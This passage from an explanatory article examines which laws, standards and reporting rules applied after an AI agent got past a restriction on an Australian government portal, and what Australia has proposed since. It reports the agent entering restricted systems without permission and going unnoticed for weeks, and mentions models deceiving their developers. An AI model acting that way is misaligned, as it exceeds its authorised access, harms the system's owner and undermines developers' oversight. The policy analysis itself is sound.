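| ISO/IEC 42001 | If OpenAI was certified at the time, records and correction of any breach of the standard | The certifier |
| EU code of practice | A report to the AI Office, if the code covered the model and the incident was serious enough | The Commission, through the AI Act |
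| California's SB 53 | Compliance with OpenAI's own framework; a report only for certain severe incidents | California's attorney general |
| White House accord | Nothing, since the companies signed it three months later | Nobody |
| Australian criminal law | No intentional access to restricted data by someone who knows it is unauthorised | Australian police and prosecutors |

None of them clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The controls listed in ISO/IEC 42001 include a plan for informing *users* of an AI system about incidents, but the Australian agency was not using the agent. SB 53 requires reports mainly when someone has died or been injured, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Even then, the report would have gone to California's emergency services, not the Australian government. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian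 parliament that they could decide whether to report such incidents, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Criminal law looks more promising because the agent got past a restriction on a government computer, but intent would be hard to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI meant to obtain the files and knew it had no permission, and the company says its models did things it did not intend. Australian law can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but applying that rule to an AI agent would be new.

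Nobody tested whether the agent broke any current law, so Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* goes beyond the evidence when it states that the agent broke none. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government, as the victim, could have made that report. Prosecutors might still have failed, but an investigation would have given officials a legal basis for demanding OpenAI's records. The basic offence of unauthorised access, however, carries a maximum of two years in prison, so on its own it would not have qualified for the faster arrangement with the United States.

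Australia's other options were modest, and none would have helped the government learn of the breach any sooner. It could accept the briefing and evidence that OpenAI offered in its email, and rely on the company to be candid. It could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. A judgment for damages could in principle be enforced in California, but the sum would be small and the claim uncertain. It could refuse to buy from OpenAI until the company agreed by contract to report future incidents quickly.

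### What Australia has proposed since

The government therefore turned to legislation. It commissioned a review, whose terms of reference, published as PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, asked whether current offences, penalties and reporting duties were adequate. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new regulator for the most advanced AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

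- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

These duties would apply to companies that operate in Australia, and the first would apply during development. They could therefore cover an internal agent like the one that entered the portal, if its developer did business there. The last duty could turn future technical standards into legal obligations without a new act of parliament, depending on how legislators word it.

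The proposals are not yet binding. The review only asked officials to consider compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to put a bill before parliament in 2027 but has not yet defined a frontier company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly".

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, with the clock starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the agent had entered the portal 54 days before the 12 August record, and OpenAI could not have reported the entry before noticing it. Closing that 54-day gap would require a duty to monitor agents while they run. Australia also caused part of the delay, because news of the email took nine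 days to reach the prime minister's office.

The review also suggested protecting companies that report early by limiting how the government could use their reports against them. This is reasonable, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to look less carefully at its own logs. But the protection should not cover evidence that investigators find independently, or a company could avoid a penalty just by sending a brief report.

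Its most interesting idea for standards bodies is a possible crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone wanted the agent to break in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. Companies accused of bribery can offer certification to ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, as evidence of such procedures.

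An AI developer would probably do the same with ISO/IEC 42001 or IEEE 7009. Courts would then have to decide whether a certified management system counts as a reasonable step, even though the auditor may never have tested the model. To strengthen the offence, a parliament could specify steps that a certificate does not cover, such as continuous monitoring of agents with internet access.

Someone would also have to judge the evidence. The government wants its AI Safety Institute to carry out the independent evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked for clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. The society would benefit from a larger role for certified professionals, as BCS would in Britain, but it is right that a duty to allow evaluation achieves little without evaluators who can recognise a dangerous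 model. Even with good evaluators, Australia would need a way to enforce that duty against a foreign laboratory that sells nothing there and does not respond to its requests.
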